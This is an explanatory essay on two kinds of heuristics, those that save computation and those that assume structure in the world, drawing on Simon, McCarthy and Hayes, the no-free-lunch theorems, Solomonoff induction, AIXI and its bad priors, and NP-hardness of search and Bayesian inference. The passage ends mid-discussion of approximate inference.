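# Heuristics that save computation and heuristics that assume something about the world

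## What are the two kinds of heuristic, and how can they be told apart?

A heuristic is a rule that produces a belief, plan or choice without guaranteeing the best answer, or a rule that guides the search for an answer. The word comes from the Greek *heuriskein*, to find out, and Hertwig and Pachur (2015), in *Heuristics, History of*, trace it through philosophy, mathematics, economics, psychology and artificial intelligence. People and machines use heuristics because they lack information about the world, or because they have all the information they need but lack the time or memory to work out what follows from it. Everyday names such as "mental shortcut" and "rule of thumb" cover both situations, and much of the confusion about why simple rules work comes from treating the two as one.

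Chess is the standard example of a problem where computation is missing, not information. Both players know the rules and see the whole board, so the best move in any position already follows from what they know, but nobody can work it out. With about 30 legal moves at each turn and games of about 40 moves a side, there are roughly 30⁸⁰, or 10¹¹⁸, possible sequences from the opening position. Simon and Schaeffer (1992), in *The game of chess*, describe the difficulty of chess as computational, and the available computation doesn't come close to covering the tree of possible games, however it is used. Good human players cope by looking at almost none of the tree. According to Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality*, experts seldom consider as many as 100 branches before they move.

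Now suppose someone has to say which of two foreign cities has more inhabitants. The computation is trivial, just a comparison of two numbers, but she doesn't know the numbers, and thinking longer would not tell her what they are. If she has heard of only one of the cities, she can guess that it is the larger one, a rule psychologists call the recognition heuristic. This is a decent guess wherever large cities come up in news and conversation more often than small ones.

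### The basic terms

The chess player and the city guesser are both *bounded agents*, meaning that they have limited time, memory and processing speed, as every person and computer does. A *time-saving heuristic* works because it reaches a good enough answer with less computation, saving time, memory or both. A *world-assumption heuristic* works because the world tends to have the structure that the heuristic relies on.

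Statisticians and computer scientists have more exact words for assumptions about the world. One is *prior*, the set of probabilities an agent gives its hypotheses before it sees the data. Suppose a coin comes up heads three times in a row, and it must be either fair or two-headed. An agent that began by giving the two-headed coin a probability of 1% should now give it about 7%, while an agent that began at 50% should now give it about 89%. Both saw the same tosses and did the same arithmetic, so the difference comes entirely from their priors.

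*Inductive bias* is the wider term for whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) uses a still broader definition from machine learning, which counts anything other than the data that influences the learner's conclusion. It contrasts a robot that learns to move its joints by trial and error, which relies on data, with a newborn gazelle, which runs shortly after birth and relies heavily on inductive bias. Hertwig and Pachur describe inductive bias as a theoretical bet about the structure of the environment. The term is not a criticism, because a learner that made no such bet would have no grounds for any prediction. The bet can be written as a prior or as a rule such as "the city I recognise is larger".

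### Two tests

It is often hard to tell from a rule alone which kind of heuristic it is. Two tests help, though their names here are only labels because the literature has no standard ones. A rule passes the *free-computation test* if it would still help when computation took no time or resources. It passes the *full-knowledge test* if it would still help an agent that knew every rule and fact that defines its problem. A world-assumption heuristic passes the free-computation test and fails the full-knowledge test, and a time-saving heuristic does the reverse.

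"Full knowledge" here means knowing the facts that define the problem, but not everything that follows from them. A chess player has full knowledge in this sense and still does not know whether White can force a win. If full knowledge included every consequence of those facts, the test would be useless, because the agent would never have to compute anything. Simon likewise says that questions of computational efficiency do not arise for an omniscient being, because it knows the consequences as soon as it knows the premises.

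A chess program might look six moves ahead, score the positions it finds there and play towards the best score. If computation were free, its programmer would remove the six-move limit and let it search every line to the end of the game, so the limit fails the free-computation test. It passes the full-knowledge test because the program already has the complete rules of chess and still benefits from the limit. The scores (a count of the pieces, say) can be wrong, but they estimate something that the rules already determine.

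By contrast, the recognition heuristic would be just as useful with unlimited computation, because computation can't supply the missing population figures. Someone who already knows both figures doesn't need the heuristic.

Preferring the simpler hypothesis is a less obvious case. Suppose a scientist has ten measurements that lie on a straight line. The line fits them, but so do infinitely many wiggly curves. With unlimited computation she could examine more of the curves, but she still would not know where an eleventh measurement would fall. Simplicity gives her a reason to choose the line if simple laws are in fact more common than complicated ones. She would not need that reason if she already knew the law behind the measurements. Wang notes in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI, a theoretical agent with infinite computing resources by definition, also favours the simplest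 of the predictions that fit its observations.

The Rubik's cube is an example of reusing stored answers. Griffiths describes how researchers used a large amount of computation to find the shortest solution from every configuration, never more than 20 moves, and stored the results in a huge lookup table. A machine with unlimited computation would not need the table, because it could work out each solution afresh. Full knowledge would not make the table redundant, since how the faces turn was never in doubt. The table saves time but takes a lot of memory. The fastest human solvers memorise only between a few dozen and a few hundred sequences of turns, and their method could fit into a short booklet, but they need around 50 moves.

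| Rule | Still helps if computation is free? | Still helps with full knowledge? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the chess search at six moves | No | Yes | Time-saving |
| Prefer the simpler hypothesis, because simple ones are more often true | Yes | No | World-assumption |
| Guess that the recognised city is larger | Yes | No | World-assumption |
| Reuse a stored answer to the same problem | No | Yes | Time-saving |

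The table's entry on simplicity includes a reason because the tests classify a rule together with the reason for following it. Wang describes several positions on the preference for simple concepts in science. Some people hold that it needs no justification, and others that simpler concepts are more likely to be true. Wang thinks that simpler concepts are just easier to use. On his view, the preference exists to save effort, so unlimited computation would make it pointless, and the two verdicts in the table would swap.

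Stored answers show the same dependence. The table of cube solutions will never go out of date. A commuter who remembers that her train leaves from platform 2 is also reusing a stored answer, but she assumes that the timetable has not changed, and no amount of calculation could replace her memory. Some rules legitimately pass both tests. Simon describes a scheme for planning factory production that approximated costs with a quadratic function, which reduced both the computation and the data that the planners needed.

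### Earlier ways of drawing the line

The word "heuristic" has been used for both kinds. In the thirteenth century the Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull built a device of six concentric discs, each with nine attributes, which a user could turn to generate every combination. Taking one attribute from each disc gives 9⁶, or 531,441, combinations. Later scholars saw how quickly such schemes grow and looked for ways to reach a solution without listing every possibility, and early AI adopted this sense of the word. Economists, by contrast, needed a way to choose when nobody knows the probabilities. One of their answers, the maximin rule, ignores the probabilities and picks the option with the best worst case. Hertwig and Pachur tell both stories as the history of one idea, which is fair to how the word has been used, but the maximin rule deals with missing information and does not address computing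 time.

*Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) gives the clearest early statement of the divide. It splits intelligence into an epistemological part and a heuristic part. The epistemological part represents the world in such a form that the solution of a problem follows from the facts expressed. The heuristic part is the mechanism that uses this information to find the solution and decide what to do. To illustrate the separation, McCarthy and Hayes imagine a "Missouri program", with the motto "Show me", that has only the epistemological part. It does not look for plans or proofs. An experimenter gives it the steps of a proof, which it checks, and if the proof shows that it should do something, it does it. Such a program could contain everything one needs to know about chess but would never find a good move by itself.

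McCarthy and Hayes use "heuristic" differently from psychologists of judgement, applying it only to the computational side. McCarthy's later *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* describes the heuristic problems as how to search spaces of possibilities and how to match patterns. The recognition heuristic would not belong there. It does not fit well on the epistemological side either, because that side deals mostly with cases in which the facts, once properly expressed, settle the answer, and the city guesser's facts do not. Her rule comes closest to one of the open questions that McCarthy and Hayes list, which is how a system should use observations to get knowledge about the world. Their epistemological part also covers matters unrelated to assumptions, such as whether a notation can express a given fact at all. For example, a description of the world as particles and forces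 may be true, but nobody can use it to say that John is at home.

In 1955 Herbert Simon, an economist, psychologist and one of the founders of AI, called for an account of rational behaviour that fits "the access to information and the computational capacities" that organisms actually have (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*). He used the term *bounded rationality* for the rationality of agents with limited information and computation. He later distinguished *substantive* rationality, behaviour that suits the agent's goals under the given conditions, from *procedural* rationality, behaviour that results from appropriate deliberation. The travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a list of cities, shows why he wanted the second notion. Checking every tour would eventually find the best one, but no computer can finish doing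 so for a long list, so a useful theory of rationality for this problem has to describe good procedures for finding good tours.

One such procedure is *satisficing*, which means setting a level of aspiration, looking at options one at a time and stopping at the first that reaches it. Simon's chess players do this when they settle on a move that is good enough. Their rule is time-saving by both tests, because the rules of chess already implied the merits of the moves they never examined. A house-hunter can follow the same rule, but the tests then give different answers than they do for chess. She can't deduce what the next house is like from what she knows, so she has to go and see it. With free computation she would still need a stopping rule, but with full knowledge of every house on the market she wouldn't, apart from the small effort of comparing them. A satisficing rule can therefore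 make up for a shortage of either computation or information.

Simon's best-known image does not clearly separate the two kinds of heuristic either. He compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task environment as one blade and the actor's computing capacity as the other. The size of the chess tree is a feature of the task environment, but it is also what makes chess a computational problem, so the environment blade can't simply be matched with missing information and the actor blade with missing computation. Explaining either a time-saving heuristic or a world-assumption heuristic requires both blades, since even the recognition rule needs a mind that can tell a familiar name from a new one.

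David Marr, who studied vision, divided explanations into levels. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, separates the nature of a computation from the algorithm that carries it out, and both from the mechanisms and the hardware. The standard version has three levels, usually called computational, algorithmic and implementational. The computational level covers what the system has to work out and why, and assumptions about the world often enter there. For instance, the visual system has to decide which elements in a scene belong to the same object, and it can use the fact that parts of one object usually lie close together. Shortcuts that save computation seem to belong to the algorithmic level.

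The match is only rough. In Marr's account, the choice of algorithm depends on the problem as well as the hardware, so facts about the world also shape the algorithmic level. Griffiths places limits on computation at the computational level. He treats making the best use of a brain with fixed processing power as part of the problem human minds have to solve, and asks what an ideal solution would look like. On that approach, a shortcut can be the ideal solution.

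Wang puts both shortages into the definition of intelligence. He counts a system as intelligent if it can adapt to its surroundings "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". But he draws the boundary between the two shortages differently from the full-knowledge test. For Wang, a system has sufficient knowledge when it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources when it can run that procedure. Suppose a beginner knows how the faces of a Rubik's cube turn but knows no method for solving it. She lacks knowledge by Wang's definition, but only computation by the full-knowledge test, because every method that works follows from how the faces turn.

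Wang also doubts that the two shortages should be separated. His *Intelligence under restriction* argues that AI systems typically assume insufficiency in some respects and sufficiency in others, and that researchers who take on one difficulty at a time are splitting up a single problem. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whose definition measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, reject the half of Wang's definition that concerns resource limits. They call adding such limits "either superfluous, or wrong", because if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Wang replies that people do not usually consider it intelligent to solve a problem by trying every possibility and picking the best.

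That dispute is about what counts as intelligence, and the distinction between heuristics does not depend on its outcome. Wang's objection to the separation is more relevant, and he is surely right that real agents nearly always face both shortages together. But the tests apply to individual rules. A doctor in an emergency room lacks both information and time, and we can still ask of each rule she follows whether faster thinking or more complete test results would make it unnecessary.

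### Different failures and different remedies

The distinction matters because the two kinds of heuristic fail in different ways. A world-assumption heuristic fails where the world lacks the structure the rule relies on. The city guesser will go wrong about a small town made famous by a battle, even if she thinks carefully.

Simon describes an experiment in which people see a random sequence of two symbols, one appearing 70% of the time and the other 30%, and earn a reward each time they correctly predict the next symbol. Always naming the more common symbol would make them right 70% of the time, but almost nobody does this. People act as though the sequence had a pattern and try to continue it. They end up naming each symbol about as often as it occurs, which makes them right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Looking for patterns is sensible in most places, but in this experiment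 extra effort only produces more elaborate patterns that aren't real. People would do better with a different assumption, or if somebody told them the sequence was random.

A time-saving heuristic fails when the answer lies in the part of the computation that the agent skipped. A chess program that searches six moves ahead can lose to a checkmate on the seventh. More information about chess would not help, because the program already has all of it. A faster machine, more time, or an algorithm that discards hopeless lines early would let it search deeper.

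The available remedies also differ between machine builders and people. Griffiths observes that the amount of data a machine can learn from depends mostly on its builder's budget. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion tokens of text, which would take more than 5,000 years to speak aloud at 150 words a minute. A human being has to learn everything from well under a million hours of experience. So a machine's builder can often make up for a poor inductive bias by buying data, while people depend on having a good one. Griffiths classifies this human limitation as one of *time*, because a short life provides little data, but in the terms used here it is a shortage of information. When computation is short, an engineer can add processors, but a person has only one brain and has to make problems smaller, using methods such as subgoals and remembered solutions.

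There are also remedies for missing information that don't involve better reasoning, and Simon lists several that firms use. Firms collect better data. They also hold inventories and buy insurance so that a wrong forecast costs less, make their products more distinctive so that a competitor's moves matter less, and look for more options when all the ones they have found are risky.

You can't tell from a wrong answer alone how to fix it. If a factory keeps producing too much, its planners may lack reliable figures on demand, or they may have good figures but use a planning method so simplified that it misses the best schedule. A market survey would help only in the first case, and a faster computer only in the second.

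## Why would a reasoner with unlimited computation still need assumptions about the world?

Even with an infinitely fast computer, a factory's planners could not calculate from past sales alone what their customers will want next year. Those sales are compatible with many futures, and the computer could only work out what each would mean for production. Any reasoner that must generalize from cases it has seen to cases it hasn't has the same problem, as a simple counting argument shows.

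Suppose a castaway finds four kinds of berry on an island: red smooth, red hairy, black smooth and black hairy. Each kind is either safe or poisonous. She has eaten both red kinds without harm and has to predict whether each black kind is safe. There are four possible outcomes, and all of them fit her experience. The table shows how many of the two black kinds she would get right with each of three predictions.

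| The truth about the black kinds | Predicts both safe | Predicts both poisonous | Predicts only smooth safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Only smooth safe | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only hairy safe | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both poisonous | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The remaining prediction, that only the hairy kind is safe, also gets one of the two unseen kinds right on average. So whatever she predicts, she does no better on average than she would by tossing a coin. Unlimited computation wouldn't help, because she can already list all four possibilities, and the list doesn't favour any of them.

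Learning from earlier outcomes does not change how many possible histories a rule predicts correctly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, imagine someone who predicts each morning whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier bowls were. Over three mornings, there are eight possible histories. A rule needs one guess for the first morning, two for the second (one for each possible past) and four for the third, so there are 2⁷, or 128, possible rules. Some continue patterns, some bet against them, and some ignore the past. Every rule is right on all three mornings in exactly one history, on two mornings in three histories, on one morning in three others, and on no mornings in the remaining history.

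David Hume made the underlying point in 1739–1740. According to the website *No Free Lunch Theorems*, he held that seeing two things occur together, however often, gives us no reason to infer anything about things we have not experienced.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, extended the counting argument to learning algorithms in general. He scored a learner only on cases outside its training data, since otherwise it could do well just by memorizing that data. He showed that for any two algorithms A and B, there are (loosely speaking) as many possible truths for which A makes fewer errors as there are for which B does. This holds even when one algorithm looks absurd. Cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods, holds back part of the data, trains each method on the rest, and keeps the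 one that makes the fewest errors on the held-back part. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the one that makes the most errors, and by Wolpert's count it does just as well.

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved a companion result for search. A search algorithm looks for the highest or lowest value of an unknown function by evaluating one point after another, and can use the values found so far to choose the next point. Averaged over all possible functions, every search algorithm finds the same distribution of values after the same number of evaluations.

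Suppose three holes, A, B and C, each contain either gold or nothing, which gives eight possible arrangements. A digger starts with A, then tries B if she found gold and C if she didn't. Each of the four possible results (gold twice, gold then nothing, nothing then gold, nothing twice) occurs in two of the eight arrangements. Any other plan for digging two of the holes gives the same counts. For the same reason, an algorithm that always climbs uphill is no better at finding the highest point, averaged over all possible landscapes, than one that always goes downhill.

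These theorems already place no limit on computation. Wolpert and Macready count only the distinct points an algorithm evaluates, not its running time, so an algorithm could compute for a billion years between two evaluations without improving its average performance. But they also intend the theorem to cover problems like the travelling salesman problem, where the function is fully specified but nobody knows its lowest point. Evaluating a tour is computation, so a reasoner with unlimited computation would evaluate them all. The search theorem is therefore relevant to such a reasoner only where an evaluation reveals something new about the world, as digging a hole does.

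### Is the uniform average a fair assumption?

Both theorems depend on giving every possible truth the same weight in the average, which is a much stronger assumption than it looks. It makes each unseen case a fresh coin toss, so a learner can't use experience to predict the next case, and all learners do equally well. Rao and colleagues, whose criticism Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss, describe the uniform average as the definition of a random universe in which learning is impossible.

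The real world does not look like that universe. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures the difference with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. That program is much shorter than the data when the data have patterns, but not otherwise. At most 1 in 512 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more, so a dataset drawn uniformly at random almost certainly won't compress by much. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in real tables and image collections, and the compressed labels were far too short for the originals to have been random.

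They also found that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns well outside the domains they were built for. They rearranged tables of advertising clicks and airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for vision, which still generalised to new rows. GPT-3 gave higher probability to number sequences that followed simple rules, and so did untrained language models.

Wolpert accepts that the real world is non-uniform and says this is why some algorithms do better in practice. But he asks what justifies assuming a particular non-uniform distribution before seeing any evidence, since as many priors favour algorithm A as favour algorithm B. Wolpert and Macready similarly argue that knowing a problem has some structure doesn't justify using any particular algorithm, because the algorithm has to match the problem's actual structure.

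Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that counting priors only moves the uniform average up one level, where it still needs a justification. They think it is up to Wolpert to provide one, and that he has not. They do accept a weaker claim that needs no average, which is that every algorithm that goes from data alone to a conclusion does badly in some situation where another such algorithm does well. For example, the castaway who always predicts that new berries are safe will fail on an island where the black ones are poisonous, while a more suspicious castaway would succeed there.

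I think they are right about this. The uniform average would make every learner equally good, but nobody has shown that we should accept it. The present question needs only the weaker claim that no learner succeeds everywhere, which holds without the average and means that choosing a learner is betting on some worlds over others. The evidence from Goldblum and colleagues suggests that a preference for simplicity has worked across a wide range of problems, but it can't show that the next problem will be like the earlier ones unless we already trust induction. On the theoretical side, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that a learning method can be justified relative to a chosen set of hypotheses, but that no choice of hypotheses, including simple ones, has an absolute justification.

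### Mitchell's unbiased learner

An older argument is only about the learner, so it avoids the dispute about how to weight possible worlds. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, Mitchell (1980) considers a learner with no inductive bias. This learner starts with every possible way of sorting the cases into yes and no, crosses out those that contradict what it has seen, and has no reason to prefer any of the rest.

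For any case the learner hasn't seen, exactly half of the generalisations that fit its examples give the answer yes and half give no, because each one that gives yes is paired with one that gives no and agrees with it on every other case. A vote among them is therefore always a tie, and the learner can do no more than repeat the answers it has been given, as if it were looking them up in a list.

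The castaway could instead have a bias, and consider only hypotheses on which all the berries are alike, or on which colour alone or skin alone decides whether a berry is safe. Only two of these six hypotheses fit her experience with the red berries: either every kind is safe, or only the red kinds are. She still doesn't know whether the black berries are safe, but she can conclude that the two black kinds are alike, so if she finds out about one, she won't need to taste the other. She can conclude this because she ignores most of the possibilities, and she will be wrong if skin and colour matter together.

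Mitchell lists several places from which a learner might reasonably take its bias:

- Factual knowledge of the domain. A botanist may know that related plants tend to contain the same poisons.
- The intended use of what it learns. If eating a poisonous berry is much worse than going hungry for a day, the learner should prefer a narrow generalisation about which berries are safe.
- Knowledge of where the training examples came from. A teacher may have picked them to show exactly where a boundary lies.
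- A preference for simple and general hypotheses.
- Analogy with generalisations that it has already learned.

The intended use is the only one of these that isn't an assumption about the world. It tells the learner which mistakes would do the most harm, so a castaway can call unknown berries poisonous without believing that most of them are. The others work only when they fit the facts. For example, a pupil who assumes that his teacher chose her examples carefully would be misled if she hadn't.

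### Solomonoff's prior and AIXI

If a learner must have a bias, the next best thing to having none might be a bias that rules out nothing a computer could produce. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior, which assumes that some program generated the data and gives shorter programs more weight.

Defining the prior requires choosing a *universal machine*, a computer that can run any program that any other computer can run. Its programs are strings of 0s and 1s. A program of length L bits gets the weight 2⁻ᴸ, the chance of producing exactly that program by tossing a coin for each bit. (With suitable rules about where a program ends, the weights add up to no more than 1.) The prior probability of a sequence of observations is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with that sequence. To predict the next observation, the reasoner discards every program whose output disagrees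 with the observations so far, then gives each possible next observation a probability proportional to the total weight of the remaining programs that predict it.

Suppose only two programs survive, one of 10 bits, which predicts a 1, and one of 13 bits, which predicts a 0. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, a ratio of eight to one, so the next observation is a 1 with probability 8/9. Infinitely many programs actually survive, but the long ones have very little weight.

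Solomonoff's method only predicts. Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent that also acts, and called the result AIXI. In Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, the agent and its environment take turns: the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. If the agent knew how the environment worked, it could simply choose the actions with the highest expected total reward. AIXI doesn't know, so it replaces the true environment with a weighted mixture of all the computable ones. At each turn it does the following:

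1. It considers every program that could be the environment, meaning every program that reads actions and returns observations and rewards.
2. It discards those that would have returned something different in response to its past actions.
3. It gives each remaining program of length L the weight 2⁻ᴸ.
4. It works out, for each available action, the total future reward to expect on average over these programs, on the assumption that it will go on choosing in the best way as it learns more.
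5. It takes the action with the highest expected total.

No computer can carry out this procedure, however fast it is. Besides the infinite number of programs, some of them run forever without returning anything, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all the programs that never finish. A computer could run more and more programs for longer and longer and so add to the weights, but it would not know how much weight was still missing. AIXI therefore needs the results of computations that no machine could ever complete. (Hutter also defines a computable version, AIXItl, with limits on the length and running time of the programs it uses.)

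AIXI is a good subject for the free-computation test because it has more computation than any physical machine could. Hutter points out that unlimited computation would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature. AIXI still has to start from a prior. He describes it as a theory without adjustable parameters that assumes only that the environment follows a computable probability distribution. His description leaves out an assumption that is easy to miss.

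### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. One machine might have a one-symbol instruction for printing the digits of pi while another needs a page of code, so pi would count as simpler on the first machine. Solomonoff's prior has to use one machine as its reference, and its definition doesn't determine which.

The usual defence is that the choice of universal machine makes only a limited difference, but that limit can be very large. Any universal machine can imitate any other, so a translator program of some fixed length, say 100 bits, lets the second machine run everything written for the first. A program therefore needs at most 100 extra bits on the second machine. Those 100 bits can still lower its weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and someone could choose a machine that needs a far longer translator.

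*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) discusses Markus Müller's attempt to find a natural universal machine that everyone should use. He looked for a stable distribution over universal machines based on how easily they can simulate one another, but none exists. Another idea is to accept only machines with short translators to and from some sensible reference machine, but as Leike and Hutter observe, this leaves open which reference machine is sensible. Priors that favour fast programs as well as short ones also require a choice of machine.

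### Two bad priors for AIXI

Leike and Hutter built two priors to show how much harm a poor choice of prior can do. Both are universal, meaning that they give some weight to every environment in the class AIXI considers.

The *indifference prior* applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Leike and Hutter design a machine that reads the first m bits of each program as a scrambling key. If the agent has two possible actions, a 1 in the key swaps them at that step and a 0 leaves them alone. All keys have the same length, so they get the same weight. For every environment in which one action is rewarded at step five, there is another of equal weight in which the other action is rewarded instead. AIXI therefore expects the same reward whatever it does. Experience doesn't help, because each step has its own bit in the key. The agent's actions depend only on how its designer told it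 to break ties.

The *dogmatic prior* can make AIXI follow almost any fixed plan. It can be built for any computable policy, such as "do nothing". It gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves just like AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. The small remaining weight goes to the ordinary mixture.

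Suppose rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the threat has about 99% of the total weight and the ordinary mixture about 1%. If AIXI deviates, it expects at most about 0.01, because it gets nothing in the 99% case and at most 1 in the other. If it expects more than 0.01 from doing nothing, it will do nothing. Deviating might be worthwhile only when the expected reward from doing nothing falls to about that level.

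The resulting behaviour can be worse than chance. In a game that awards one point for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, while random guessing would get half of them. Given a row of slot machines, AIXI can get stuck on any machine that pays anything at all. The choice of prior also affects Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which averages an agent's success over environments weighted by a universal prior. With a suitable prior, an agent that does nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, whereas Hutter had earlier described AIXI as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

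Nobody would choose these priors by accident, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind them unnatural. The indifference prior requires a machine on which every program is longer than the agent's whole lifetime, and it stops working if the agent lives longer than planned. The dogmatic prior is harder to dismiss. At the weights above, an ordinary program needs only about seven extra bits on the dogmatic machine, and a simple policy takes few bits to describe, so requiring short translators would not reliably exclude it. The results show that unlimited computation does not supply a sensible prior, so someone has to choose one. They don't show that AIXI would behave badly with such a prior.

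### Why more data helps a predictor but may not help an agent

In pure prediction, a bad prior is only a temporary problem, because evidence eventually corrects it. Suppose a program of K bits generates the observations and starts with weight 2⁻ᴷ, and the predictor always chooses the prediction backed by the most weight. Whenever it makes a mistake, programs holding at least half of the remaining weight were wrong, and it discards them. After n mistakes, the total weight is therefore at most 2⁻ⁿ. But the total can never fall below 2⁻ᴷ, because the true program is never wrong. So the predictor makes at most K mistakes, however long the sequence is.

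Changing the reference machine adds at most the length of the translator to K. If the translator is 100 bits long, using the wrong machine causes at most 100 extra mistakes, which would hardly matter over a million observations. With only 50 observations, though, the guarantee allows every prediction to be wrong, so it doesn't help the castaway with her two untasted berries.

The argument also relies on the predictor seeing the next observation whatever it predicted. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. In the dogmatic case, the environment with the threat and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions as long as AIXI follows the policy, so their relative weights never change. AIXI can test the threat only by deviating, and its prior assigns deviating a very low expected value. Meanwhile, it can predict everything that happens to it extremely well. AIXI learns the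 true value of the policy it follows, but it may never learn the value of the alternatives.

One exception is an agent that cares only about the next reward, which succeeds at sequence prediction because a threat of endless punishment doesn't affect its choices. Evidence can also overcome the prior in certain environments where no action does permanent damage, provided that the agent looks further ahead as time goes on. The best policy under the prior then approaches the best policy for the true environment.

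Elsewhere the agent needs an extra push to explore. Leike and Hutter describe one such design, Tor Lattimore's BayesExp. Whichever machine defines its prior, its average performance approaches the best that is still attainable in every environment in the class. To achieve this, it has to try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Because the standard is only what is still attainable, an agent in an inescapable trap can meet it by doing the best that anyone could do there. An agent that explores freely assumes that its mistakes will be reversible, and in a world with traps it can't check this without risking falling into one.

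## Why does a reasoner that knows the rules still need shortcuts?

Unlike AIXI, a chess player knows what kind of world she is in. Her only difficulty is computational, because the number of possible continuations multiplies with every turn she looks ahead.

### Combinatorial explosion

With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are 30 possible lines of play after one turn, 900 after two and 27,000 after three. After six turns there are 30⁶, or about 729 million. Computer scientists call this kind of growth *combinatorial explosion*. Even a computer that is a thousand times faster can search only about two turns further in the same time.

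Allen Newell, another of the founders of AI, and Herbert Simon argued in 1976 that the job of intelligence is to avoid this explosion. One of their examples was a simple equation like 7X + 4 = 3X + 12. It could be solved by trying one number after another until one fits, but someone who knows algebra subtracts 3X from both sides, subtracts 4, divides by 4 and gets X = 2. She doesn't have to explore alternatives because every step brings her closer to the answer. Newell and Simon therefore didn't see a large search as a sign of intelligence, since an intelligent system needs to search less.

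Considering only the most promising options usually delays the point at which there are too many possibilities to examine, but doesn't prevent it. A chess player who considers only three plausible moves at each turn has 729 lines to examine after six turns, far fewer than if she considered every legal move, but after nineteen turns she has more than a billion.

Newell and Simon added that selective search can work only if the solutions follow some pattern. If solutions were scattered at random, no search method could be expected to beat trying options blindly, just as no plan for where to dig for gold beats another when every arrangement of the gold is equally likely. But in chess and algebra the pattern comes from the rules, so a reasoner can discover it without collecting new facts.

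They also doubted that a computer could play good chess by brute force, although they knew of no theoretical reason why it couldn't. They underestimated hardware. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with an enormous search. But even Deep Blue had to skip hopeless lines and estimate who was winning long before the end of the game.

### Problems with no known fast method

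Perhaps every hard problem has a method like algebra that nobody has discovered yet. The theory of NP-hardness gives a reason to doubt this.

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every yes answer has a short proof that is quick to check. A University of Illinois lecture gives the example of colouring a graph with a limited number of colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring can be very hard, but a proposed colouring is quick to check.

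Another problem in NP is *satisfiability*, which asks whether a list of conditions can all hold at once. Suppose a dinner host has two conditions. She must invite Ann or Bob (or both), and if she invites Ann she must also invite Carl. With three possible guests, there are eight guest lists to try. With 50 there are 2⁵⁰, and a computer that checks a billion lists a second would need about 13 days to try them all. With 100 it would need about 40 trillion years.

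A problem is *NP-hard* if an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for every problem in NP. Satisfiability and the travelling-salesman problem are both NP-hard. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most experts believe none exists, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no method for such a problem can be both fast and correct on every case, though many individual cases may still be easy.

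### Reasoning with known probabilities

Uncertainty doesn't remove the difficulty. A reasoner can know every relevant probability and still be unable to work out what they imply.

A *Bayesian network* is a compact way to write down how uncertain things depend on one another. It has a node for each variable, such as a disease or a symptom, and arrows into that node from the variables that directly influence it. Each node has a table that gives the probability of its values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. *Inference* means calculating the probability of some variables given the observed values of others, for example the probability of pneumonia in a patient with a fever and a cough. If a network has 30 yes-or-no variables and at most three arrows lead into each, 240 numbers are enough to define it. But those variables have over a billion combinations of values,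 and the simplest method of inference adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that fit the observations.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that the proof works by encoding satisfiability problems as networks. For the dinner party, a fair coin decides whether each guest comes, each condition has a node that is true when the guest list meets it, and a final node is true when all the conditions hold. (With many conditions, a chain of intermediate nodes keeps the tables small.) Four of the eight guest lists meet both conditions, so the final node is true with probability 4/8. In general, its probability is above zero exactly when some acceptable guest list exists, so a method that always calculated it quickly would also solve satisfiability quickly. Students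 construct a network of this kind in the University of Washington's *CSE 573 Assignment 4*. The probability also gives the number of acceptable lists, and complexity theorists believe that counting solutions is much harder than finding out whether one exists.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating a probability to a guaranteed accuracy is NP-hard. They considered two kinds of guarantee. A *relative* approximation has to be within some factor of the true probability, such as two. This is hard because a number within a factor of two of zero must itself be zero, so even a rough estimate would be enough to tell whether an acceptable guest list exists.

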